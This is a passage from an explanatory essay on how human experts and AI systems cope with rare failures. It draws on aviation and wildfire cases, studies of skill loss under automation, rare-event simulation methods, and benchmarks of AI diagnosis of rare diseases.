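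No procedure fitted the situation. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and this aircraft never got much above 3,000. According to the NTSB, the airline's simulator exercise started at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine restarting, so pilots never had to practise landing without power. Investigators contacted other A320 operators and found that none of them trained pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude either. Pilots learned about landing on water from a slide presentation, which assumed that at least one engine was still running.

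Sullenberger chose the river by reasoning about the alternatives. He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if the plane fell short. Another airport, Teterboro, was too far away, while the river was long, smooth and wide enough. He also started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator, immediately after the engines lost thrust, perhaps as much from habit as from reasoning. The crew never got far enough through the checklist to reach this step, and investigators called it critical because it kept the electricity on and preserved the automatic protection against stalling.

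Investigators tested the decision to land on the river in a simulator in Toulouse. Pilots who knew what was coming tried to return to LaGuardia or reach Teterboro, and in 8 of the 15 usable runs they turned immediately and landed safely. A crew without warning would have needed time to understand what had happened, so one pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, and the attempt failed. According to later calculations with flight-planning software, a pilot could wait at most about 16 seconds and still reach LaGuardia.

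A single delayed run is weak evidence, but even a pilot who turned immediately had only about a 50% chance of reaching a runway, and falling short could have killed people on the ground as well. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. Airbus agreed in a filing quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010), calling a return to LaGuardia technically feasible but the river the most appropriate choice.

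The crew also made mistakes. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, because he could not tell how badly damaged they were. Sullenberger thought he was keeping a safe speed, but over the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin against stalling. This made it harder to soften the landing and contributed to the fuselage damage. Investigators attributed the error partly to stress and workload, and found that other alarms had probably suppressed the low-speed warning.

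Few pilots would have landed much more gently. When investigators had pilots practise the water landing in the simulator, only 1 of 12 usable attempts came in as shallow as the aircraft's certification assumed, and an Airbus test pilot flew that one.

Luck helped too. AVweb's *NTSB Releases “Miracle” Report* (2010) lists good visibility, calm winds, rafts on board and nearby rescuers among the reasons everyone survived. The first ferry reached the plane within about four minutes. The ferry company had been running monthly drills, so practice also contributed to the rescue.

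### The Mann Gulch fire

Sixty years earlier, another improvisation saved the man who thought of it but not the men he tried to save with him. On August 5, 1949, a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed near a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana. Rothermel's *Mann Gulch Fire* (1993) reconstructs their last minutes from survivors' accounts, searches of the site and models of how fires spread. He cautions that the times are estimates, even though some look precise.

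The 15 smokejumpers and a local fire guard were walking down towards the Missouri River when they saw that the fire had got ahead of them and blocked the route. At about 5:45 in the afternoon they turned round and hurried back up the slope. As the trees thinned into dry grass, the fire behind them sped up. At about 5:53 the foreman, Wagner Dodge, told his men to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later, with the fire about 50 yards away, he stopped and lit a second fire in the grass. He meant the crew to shelter with him in the burned patch, where the main fire would have little fuel.

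At the speeds Rothermel estimated, the main fire would have covered those 50 yards in 15 to 30 seconds. None of the men near Dodge joined him. In a statement reprinted by Wildfire Today, he describes lying in the burned patch with a wet handkerchief over his mouth and nose while the flames passed. Gusts of hot air almost lifted him off the ground, but he got up without a burn. Two other men reached safety, and the remaining thirteen died.

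Dodge was an experienced foreman, but nobody seems to have taught him this technique. He testified that September before the U.S. Forest Service's review board (*Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire*, 1949). According to an encyclopedia article, *Mann Gulch Fire*, he said he had never heard of anyone lighting such a fire, and that it had just seemed "logical". This comes close to Hatano and Inagaki's idea of adaptive expertise, since he knew why fires need fuel and worked out what to do from that.

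The idea was new to Dodge, but a precedent was on record. In James Fenimore Cooper's 1827 novel *The Prairie*, an old trapper saves his companions from a grass fire by the same method. A learning system trained on enough text might have picked up the method, but it would still have had to match it to the situation within seconds.

Dodge was lucky to be standing in grass, a fine fuel. 100 Fires Project (2023) describes escape fires as a last resort in fine fuels. A few minutes earlier he had been among denser trees, where an escape fire would probably have been less useful. But the grass also let the main fire catch up with the crew.

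Nobody knows why the others didn't follow him. They had seconds to take in a plan that involved walking into a fire, and they probably didn't know the foreman well. The 100 Fires Project says the way the service rotated smokejumpers made it hard for them to keep up working relationships with their leaders. Associated Press (2019) adds that one of the two other survivors was making his first jump on a fire and the other was 17. A good improvisation can fail because nobody else trusts it in time, and an AI system that had to persuade people to do something strange would face the same problem.

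### How well experts usually do

To establish a human baseline, researchers have to put many experts through the same emergency and measure what they do, because two dramatic cases aren't enough. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams did this in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their study for a general audience.

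Casner and his colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies that all airline pilots have to practise: a stall, a sudden shift of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots met each emergency both as they knew it from training and without warning, in less predictable circumstances. They responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the surprise versions were less appropriate and varied widely. The researchers suspected that the pilots had learned to carry out the responses without getting much practice at recognising when to use them.

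The sample was small, and pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die. Still, the pattern resembles what happens to a learning system when a situation is out of distribution. The pilots had repeatedly rehearsed these emergencies, which weren't rare in the usual sense and differed from the rehearsed versions only in form.

Air France Flight 447 is the best-known real example. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were unreliable for about a minute at most. If the pilots had kept the aircraft's angle and engine power steady, it would probably have flown on safely. Instead, one co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died. A stall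 warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never reacted as if they knew the plane had stalled. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not trained to handle unreliable speed readings or fly the plane by hand at high altitude.

The same investigators examined thirteen other flights on which Airbus aircraft of the same family had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Some of those crews also failed to identify the problem, but none permanently lost control. One crash in fourteen flights can't be treated as a failure rate, because the investigators chose the other thirteen for having enough recorded data to analyse. But crews clearly tended to handle the fault much better than the most famous case suggests.

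In a 2019 report, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to estimate how often pilots prevent trouble without anyone noticing. They started from an industry finding that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. They compared that with the number of accidents, assuming that human error contributes to 80% of them. By this reckoning, pilots successfully handle a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes.

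This helps balance statistics that count only errors, but it doesn't measure how often pilots succeed in rare emergencies. Most of the malfunctions were surely minor and had a checklist that fit, and many would have done no harm if the pilots had ignored them.

### Which improvisations people remember

Nobody has a similar figure for improvisation, and the available stories are a biased sample. Many people know about Sullenberger, and about the crew of United Flight 232, who steered an airliner with its engines after losing the normal controls. When an improvisation fails, investigators are more likely to record it as human error. Air France 447's co-pilot also faced a situation he had not rehearsed, but people don't usually call his response improvisation.

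Suppose that experts improvise in 100 emergencies and succeed in 30. If half the successes become known as improvisations, but only a tenth of the failures do, the public record will contain 15 successes and 7 failures. That record would suggest a success rate of 68%, when the true rate was 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the information needed to replace them with real ones.

Successful improvisations can also go unrecorded. Macpherson and colleagues interviewed 59 firefighters and managers in a large British fire service and identified 34 events in which crews had improvised, mainly to save lives. Most had stayed hidden because the crews feared censure for breaking procedure. Senior managers tended to hear only about improvisations that were large, happened often or involved other breaches of the rules. The researchers relied on what firefighters were willing to tell them,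 so the collection probably leaves out some of the worst failures.

Copying a remembered success can also be dangerous, because one success shows that a method can work but not how often. Firefighters now know about escape fires largely because of Dodge. In June 2013, nineteen members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a firefighting crew, died in the Yarnell Hill fire in Arizona. According to Wildfire Today, they too had tried to burn out a refuge.

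Luck makes it even harder to learn from a rescue. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to believe that they were skilful. After a one-off emergency, people can rerun the event only in a simulator to find out whether the improviser would succeed again. The argument that AI will lag depends on experts improvising well often enough to make a difference, but the surviving evidence establishes only that some experts have improvised well.

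### How automation changes the baseline

Even a well-measured human baseline might soon change. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a control room can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch a system that nearly always works, and take over when it does something the designers didn't foresee.

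Operators in that position lose the practice that would prepare them to take over. In his talk, Reed recounts Bainbridge's argument that manual skills deteriorate without use, and that working out a new strategy in an emergency takes a good knowledge of the system. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have had those skills. Reed also points out that automation can hide a developing fault. An autopilot may keep correcting for a damaged rudder until it reaches its limit and disconnects. The pilots then suddenly face a serious problem they didn't know existed.

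Software engineers revived the argument in 2026, calling it the left-over principle. In a passage quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #516*, Stuart Rimell of Uptime Labs says that each advance in AI will leave people with more complex incidents, while they become "less and less prepared to deal with them". InfoQ warns that engineers may join an incident only after AI has done most of the initial investigation, so they lack the background they would have gained by doing it themselves. It says they may also remain accountable for decisions that they no longer have the expertise to make confidently. Drawing on Mica Endsley's work on AI, Reed adds that the better a system performs, the less attention people pay to it and the harder it becomes for them to know when to step in.

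Bainbridge's argument assumes, however, that handling routine incidents prepares people for unusual ones. The experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams suggests that practicing one form of an emergency may not prepare people well even for another form of it. If so, losing routine work might reduce engineers' readiness for unusual incidents less than Bainbridge's argument implies. But routine work also exercises skills that a novel emergency requires. Sullenberger had never landed an airliner on water, but he had flown and landed aircraft thousands of times.

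A decline in human skill also wouldn't necessarily make outcomes worse overall. If automation prevented nine out of ten serious failures and people took twice as long to resolve the tenth, total harm could still fall. The decline would matter more in a catastrophe that automation couldn't handle, because people might have to respond without the experience earlier experts had.

### Evidence that people lose skills

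The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* how doctors who had started using such software performed without it.

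One study examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, this share was 22.4% for the 648 colonoscopies they carried out without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. That increase alone might have left doctors tired or hurried, causing them to miss more adenomas. Critics also doubted that doctors who had each performed thousands of colonoscopies could lose their skill in three months. The doctors might instead have become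 less attentive because they expected the software to help, which would be a different problem from lost skill and possibly easier to reverse.

An adenoma isn't a rare failure either, since the doctors found one in roughly a quarter of patients. If the effect is real, it shows that people can get worse at a common task soon after they start sharing it with AI. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect on skills people use less often, but this study can't confirm that.

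Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the plane by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks.

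In a larger study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. This is consistent with the earlier study, because a skill can be mostly intact and still measurably worse. Neither study followed the same pilots over many years, so the size of any long-term decline is unclear.

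The findings are worrying because diagnosis is often the hard part of handling a rare failure. The crew of Air France 447 needed to work out that the speed readings had failed and later that the plane had stalled, not to fly with unusual dexterity. Those diagnoses resemble the tasks that pilots in the 2014 study found harder.

### What drills can replace

The usual answer to Bainbridge's problem is to give people artificial practice. After the Hudson landing, the NTSB recommended that airlines add a double engine failure at low altitude to initial and recurrent training. InfoQ's article recommends simulations and "game days", when engineers rehearse their response to an outage. Some of this advice comes from interested parties, including Uptime Labs, which sells practice outages. The advice may still be right, but nobody in this debate has measured how much such exercises improve performance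 in a real, novel outage.

Predictable drills probably do little to prepare people for surprises. The pilots in Casner's 2013 experiment had all completed the required training, which had mostly taught them to respond to emergencies they knew were coming. Other simulator research has found that pilots handle unexpected situations better if their training included unpredictable and varied scenarios. One A320 operator told the NTSB that it used to have crews practice double engine failures at low altitude, with little time to respond. It had no checklist for that situation and ran the exercise just to make pilots think about planning.

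Drills can also teach everyone what one person improvised. Rothermel contrasts Mann Gulch with the Butte Fire of 1985, which trapped 73 firefighters but injured none of them. They used modern safety techniques and didn't have to invent a way to survive as the flames approached.

Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for such faults should teach operators general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noticed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Companies will find the expense hardest to justify for these systems, because the operators will seem to have almost nothing to do.

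## Making up for missing examples with simulation and single failures

Engineers can try to simulate failures that are too rare to wait for. If simulated failures are good enough substitutes for real ones, a shortage of real examples need not hold AI back. Engineers can use simulation to train a system to handle failures or to test how often it fails. So far, the most carefully measured successes are in testing.

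### Making rare events common

The basic technique is importance sampling, in which engineers make a rare event common in the simulator, then give each simulated failure less weight to compensate. Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously close to a driverless car on one trip in 100,000, and that the car crashes in a fifth of those cases. Cut-ins would cause two crashes per million trips, so engineers simulating ordinary traffic would need half a million trips on average to see one such crash.

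They could instead set the simulator to produce a dangerous cut-in on half of the trips. A thousand trips would then contain about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to the true probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one, which is 1/100,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/50,000. The weights of the 100 crashes add up to 0.002, and dividing by the thousand trips gives 0.000002, the correct rate of two crashes per million trips. An equally precise estimate from ordinary simulated traffic would take about 56 million trips.

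In general, let p(x) be the true probability of a sequence of events x, and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n simulated runs,

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

This is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every sequence that could really end in failure. Engineers no longer have to wait for crashes, but they do have to know p(x), which requires good data on how people ordinarily drive. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 10,000, the estimate of two per million is ten times too low, and running more simulations won't correct it.

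### Training only on the dangerous moments

With cut-ins, it is obvious which event to make more common. In heavy traffic it is harder to tell, because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over several seconds, and most combinations of manoeuvres are harmless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find the dangerous combinations. Simulated traffic drives as recorded human drivers do, except that a neural network occasionally makes a vehicle near the car under test do something hostile. The researchers rewarded the network for making the estimate of that car's crash rate more precise.

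They used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The ordinary form failed even at the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, because nearly every moment of simulated driving was safe. In dense reinforcement learning, the researchers removed the safe moments and joined the dangerous ones together, so the network learned only from choices that could have affected whether a crash happened. They identified the dangerous moments by estimating the chance of a crash within about the next second, deliberately erring on the high side. On the simpler task, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes.

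On a simulated two-lane highway, the hostile traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 per 10 million tests to 3.21 per thousand, about a 20,000-fold increase. After reweighting, the rate for each type of crash matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the tests. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around two test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

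These savings are very large, but the accuracy check compared a fast simulation with a slow one. Both used the same model of human driving, so any kind of crash missing from that model would be missing from both results. The simulations varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out factors such as weather. They also measured how often a car crashes but did not train the car to crash less. Feng and colleagues suggest training on the simulated near misses but leave that for future research.

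### A learned guide for a physical model

Climate researchers can simulate more heatwaves by focusing their computing time on the simulations that are heading towards one. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using a relatively simple climate model called PlaSim. Researchers can't simply insert a heatwave into a simulated atmosphere, because the weather before and after it has to obey the laws of physics.

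The researchers started 400 PlaSim simulations in early July. At set times, an AI forecaster trained on 100 years of PlaSim output predicted how hot either France or the US Midwest would be at the beginning of August in each simulation. An algorithm then stopped some of the simulations with cooler forecasts and duplicated ones with hotter forecasts. It kept track of the copying so the researchers could correct for it when they calculated how often each heatwave would normally occur.

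The 400 simulations accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the rarest that the researchers could check against a reference set of 50,000 ordinary simulations. Without the copying, 400 simulations were accurate only for heatwaves expected about once in 50 years or more often. For the rarest heatwaves, the method usually reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 100, although by one measure the factor for France was only 10.

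The AI forecaster was much less reliable on its own. When the researchers used it to generate 50,000 summers without PlaSim, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. It still worked well as a guide because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim calculated the weather. A learned system can therefore help with events beyond its training data if something else supplies the governing laws. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether extreme heatwaves are as frequent in PlaSim as in reality.

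### Extreme scenarios without extreme examples

An MIT method published in August 2026 appears to need even less. *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, 2026) reports that the method can generate plausible worst-case storms without information about previous extreme events. The technical paper shows that this is true only in a narrow sense.

Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, demonstrated the method by turning coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. They trained a neural network on pairs of coarse and detailed maps from only half a year. A downpour that comes once in 25 years has about a 2% chance of falling in any given half-year, so a network trained this way will usually see no example and learn to produce none. To prevent this, they trained it to minimise the sum of two terms:

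average error on the training maps + λ × distance between the network's distribution of peak rainfall and a reference distribution

The distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and moving probability further takes more work. The number λ sets the weight of this term. A network that never produced extreme rain would do badly on the second term even if it reproduced every training map perfectly.

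The reference distribution came from the full 25-year record, so although the network had few or no detailed maps of the most extreme storms to learn from, the researchers gave it information about how heavy the heaviest rain had been and how often it fell. In another experiment, they replaced the record with an assumed distribution containing more extreme rain, and the network produced heavier storms to match. Chang and Sapsis say that this result is not evidence that the assumed distribution is correct, and that an error in the reference distribution can pass directly into the scenarios.

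The method reproduced the frequency of extreme peaks much better than ordinary training, which missed them almost completely. But the average error across all the maps rose by about 8%, and the method sometimes placed an extreme storm on a day that had none. On an artificial test problem, 20 separately trained networks put the same missing peak in very different places, because the reference distribution specified the peak's height but not its location.

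A range of plausible storms may be enough for designing a seawall. It would be less useful to an AI system responding to a particular emergency, because the right response depends on where the danger is and what is causing it.

### Learning from a single failure

Engineers sometimes have records of one real failure and plenty of normal operation. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) used such records for root cause analysis, which means working out from a failure's symptoms which fault set it off. Their main case was the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022. It began with winter weather around Denver, and the airline eventually cancelled more than 16,000 flights.

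Southwest doesn't publish where it keeps its spare aircraft, so the researchers had to infer this from public arrival and departure times. They built a model of how aircraft queue and move between airports. It predicts arrival and departure times from hidden conditions, such as the number of aircraft available at each airport in the morning and the time needed to dispatch a flight. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025) describes how they then ran the model backwards to find the hidden conditions that best explained the actual times.

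The main experiment had only four days of failure to learn from, alongside nine normal days. A flexible neural network could easily fit quirks of those four days. Forcing its answers to stay close to normal would reduce that risk, but it might also hide whatever had gone wrong.

The method, CalNF, first draws five random samples from the failure days, each of which can repeat some days and omit others. A single network learns to explain each sample and the normal days, and a numerical label selects which explanation it gives. CalNF then searches for the label, often a blend of the five, that best explains all the failure days. Using one network limits how far the explanations of the failure can differ from the explanation of normal operation. The result is a range of likely hidden conditions with their probabilities.

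The analysis found longer departure delays at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas, which didn't. Yet Las Vegas and Phoenix ran increasingly short of aircraft over the following days. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for those two cities passed through Denver or Chicago Midway, which could plausibly explain how the trouble spread to places with good weather. Confirming this would require the airline's own records.

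"Single failure" slightly understates the amount of data, since each day of the crisis included about a hundred flights at the four busiest airports. The researchers also tested the method on other days of the same crisis, so the test doesn't show how well it would explain a different crisis. In another experiment, they trained it on one drone flight with a failure and ten without, then tested it on a second flight with a failure. CalNF had the best average score on both the airline and drone data, but its lead over the closest competitor was about as large as the variation between training runs.

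Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that CalNF doesn't estimate how likely another failure is. It also assumes that failures have something in common with normal operation, so it may not help with a failure that is radically different. Working out why an airline's schedule collapsed is easier than rescuing it during the collapse. According to MIT, the researchers hope to build a system that warns of such trouble in real time, but they were still working on it in 2025.

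### Scenes that no car has recorded

A learned world model is a neural network that generates a scene and then changes it in response to actions, such as a car braking. The network learns how things look and move largely from video, so engineers don't have to write this out. In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind.

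Engineers can describe a scene in words, specify the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or start from a recorded drive. The model then generates the data that the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, would record. In Waymo's demonstrations, cars encounter an elephant or a tornado, or drive into a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on its own cars' recordings is limited to what those cars have experienced. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate situations "never directly observed by our fleet". The collection is a kind of pooled record. A Waymo car in San Francisco is very unlikely to encounter an elephant on the road, but people elsewhere have filmed many elephants.

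The demonstrations show that the model can generate such scenes, which Waymo describes as highly realistic. But the company published no measurements of how closely the scenes match real camera and lidar data, or of how much safer its cars become after training in them. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) attributes the claims to Waymo and doesn't independently confirm them.

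A simulated flood could look convincing and still have the wrong physics. If the simulated tyres grip too well in deep water, the car may learn to drive into water that would sweep it away. Waymo also says quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. Its model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, and those are probably more trustworthy because they start from real events.

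Generated scenes also lack the probabilities that importance sampling needs. An engineer can generate many scenes with an elephant to see how a car would react, but can't use them to calculate the car's crash rate without separate data on how often cars meet elephants.

### United 232 and landing with engines alone

In aviation, for example, engineers learned from a single accident, the crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in July 1989. The DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight, and debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilots steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the plane crashed on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

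Only months later, according to Kolano in *Flight International*, NASA researchers began to study how to control an airliner with thrust alone. They already knew how thrust affects an aircraft, so they didn't need records of other crews attempting it. NASA explains that increasing thrust makes the plane climb and reducing it makes it descend. The plane turns right when the left engine pushes harder than the right one.

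The researchers wrote software that let a pilot choose a path with the usual autopilot controls. The computer compared this path with the one the aircraft was following and adjusted the engines to reduce the difference. This is difficult to do by hand because the aircraft responds late, typically after two seconds according to Warwick, also in *Flight International*. A pilot who sees no response may add more thrust and then overshoot, but engineers can measure the delay and write software that allows for it.

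*Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) describes the version tested on an MD-11, a three-engine airliner developed from the DC-10. On August 29, 1995, the NASA pilot Gordon Fullerton used it to make the first landing of a transport aircraft controlled by engine thrust alone. Kolano reports that the 30 hours of flight tests also included landings in which the pilot never touched the controls, and long periods of cruising with the flight-control hydraulic pumps switched off.

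One accident was enough because the laws of flight still applied after the hydraulics were lost. Ordinary flights had already provided data on how engines and airframes behave, so engineers could calculate what would happen without the control surfaces and test their calculations in flight. The accident showed them which emergency to prepare for and that thrust gave a crew some control.

This counts against the claim that handling a rare failure well always requires many examples of it. But engineers recognised what the accident meant and wrote the software, so the case isn't evidence that a learning system could have done the same. The solution also took six years, and the crew of Flight 232 had to improvise without it.

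### What a simulator leaves out

Airliners have several separate hydraulic systems so that no single fault should disable all of them. A simulator built on that assumption would never have produced Flight 232's emergency, however long it ran. It would have included engine breakups and hydraulic leaks, but no way for an engine breakup to cause the leaks.

The main limit on manufacturing examples is that a simulator contains only the failure mechanisms that somebody wrote into it or that its data imply. Suppose a driverless car crashes twice per million trips because other cars cut in front of it, and three more times because low sun blinds its cameras. If the simulator leaves out glare, more runs will shrink the estimate's margin of error, but the estimate will settle at two crashes per million trips when the true rate is five.

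Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that automated searches do find failures nobody wrote in. In one of the crashes that Feng and colleagues' network produced, one vehicle cut in ahead of the car under test while two others blocked its escape. In another, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and nearly three seconds later a different vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. The researchers had given the network only simple actions, such as speeding up, braking and changing lanes, and the network produced the combinations.

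Similar searches work in other fields. MIT News (2023) describes an algorithm that found likely failures in simulated power grids, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a team of rescue drones, and suggested repairs. It is designed to catch subtle weaknesses that a search for the most severe failure could miss. Brown University (2022) reports that researchers at Brown and MIT used a learned model to find wave conditions that interact to produce rogue waves, sometimes three times the size of the original waves.

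The reply is strongest for failures that combine familiar faults in a new way. A computer that simulated one set of three faults per second would get through all 161,700 sets from a hundred known faults in about 45 hours, or about 11 days if it tried every order. No human team could rehearse that many emergencies. Varying the timing and severity of each fault would soon make a complete search impossible, but a trained model could direct the search towards the more dangerous cases.

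However, the simulated parts have to affect each other as the real ones do. To produce Bluesky's outage, a simulator would have had to include details such as the limited supply of ports. A simpler model, in which each service either worked or didn't, could have included all of Bluesky's services without producing that outage. Engineers could add those details now, but they know to add them partly because the outage happened.

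## Rare diseases, where a case is rare only to the individual doctor

Medicine needs simulated examples less than aviation does, because doctors have published descriptions of real cases for decades. They usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are more than 7,000 known rare diseases and that over 300 million people have one. These patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis.

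Suppose a disease affects one person in a million. A family doctor with 2,000 patients has about a 0.2% chance of having a patient with it at any given time, so most doctors will never see a case. But about 8,000 people in the world have it, and somebody has probably written about a few of them.

Doctors can read those articles too, and they can look up a disease in minutes once they have thought of it, but thinking of it is the hard part. In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), Alan Beggs, who directs a rare-disease research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, says that researchers like him "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases in our heads". A program can compare a patient with all 8,000 diseases.

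This advantage is older than language models. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, fed old patient records into a program called Ada DX. In 50 of 93 cases, the correct disease was among its top five suggestions at an earlier point in the record than the doctors' own diagnosis. (The company that makes Ada DX took part in the study.)

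### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

The best-known current system is DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues built. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of their paper (2026) in February under the same title. DeepRare is a language model with more than 40 tools, and it works in five steps:

1. It picks out the symptoms from a doctor's notes and matches each one to the closest term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. "Short of breath" and "trouble breathing" become the same term.
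2. It searches the web and medical databases for those terms. It also searches a bank of 67,795 past cases for the 50 patients with the most similar terms, ranks them again with a more specialised model and discards the irrelevant ones.
3. Older diagnostic programs suggest candidates, and the language model combines everything into a provisional list. If the doctor supplies gene sequencing data, another program ranks the patient's genetic variants and the model revises the list.
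4. The model looks up each disease on the list and checks whether it fits the patient. If it rules them all out, it starts again with a wider search.
5. It gives a ranked list of likely diseases, with links to its sources.

Searching makes DeepRare much more accurate. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, ranked the correct disease first 27% of the time on its own, without searching, and 57% of the time as part of the full system.

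The 57% is an average over seven sets of test cases that weights each set equally, so a set of 40 cases counts as much as a set of 2,283. If every case counted equally, the figure would be about 44%.

### Comparisons with doctors

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians who had each worked on rare diseases for at least ten years. They started with 200 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where some of the researchers work, and dropped 37 whose notes the physicians thought too sparse to use. The hospital's full test set covers 314 diseases. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI.

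DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of the 163 remaining cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It included the correct disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. The first comparison is fairer because the physicians could list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident.

A lead of ten percentage points is about 16 patients. DeepRare also had help that the physicians may not have had, since its case bank included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. It isn't clear what the physicians read. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepRare and the physicians received only the standard terms, but a figure caption describes unprocessed outpatient notes.

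An earlier program, PhenoBrain, took on 50 physicians from five hospital departments in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (2025). The scores imply 15 patients per department, or 75 in all. PhenoBrain put the correct disease first in 49.3% of cases, the physicians in 40.7%, and physicians with outside assistance in 44.7%. The margins of error overlap. Within the top three, PhenoBrain led by 61.3% to 46.8%. (The study gives no top-five figure.)

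Results varied widely between departments. PhenoBrain scored 53.3% on kidney patients, compared with 11.7% for the physicians, but on heart patients it scored 20% and the physicians 53.3%. Senior physicians did not do significantly better than junior ones, as one would expect if even a long career includes too few cases of any one rare disease to learn from. However, a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

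A study at Boston Children's Hospital tested AI on cases that specialists had failed to diagnose, though it did not directly compare the AI with human experts. According to OpenAI, whose researchers took part, its o3 Deep Research model analysed clinical and genetic data from 376 such cases. Specialists reviewed its suggestions and confirmed 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Someone elsewhere had already made seven of these diagnoses, so 11 were new. The researchers did not measure how much time the specialists spent on wrong suggestions.

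*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes the results of early attempts to use language models on rare diseases as "mixed, often contradictory".

### Test cases that the software could look up

Many of the test cases were public long before developers trained the models. For example, one of DeepRare's test sets, LIRICAL, comes from a 2020 paper, and another, MyGene2, uses data that families and researchers had shared by May 2022. Both predate DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. A model may score well without diagnosing anything if the answer was in its training data or if it can find the answer online during the test.

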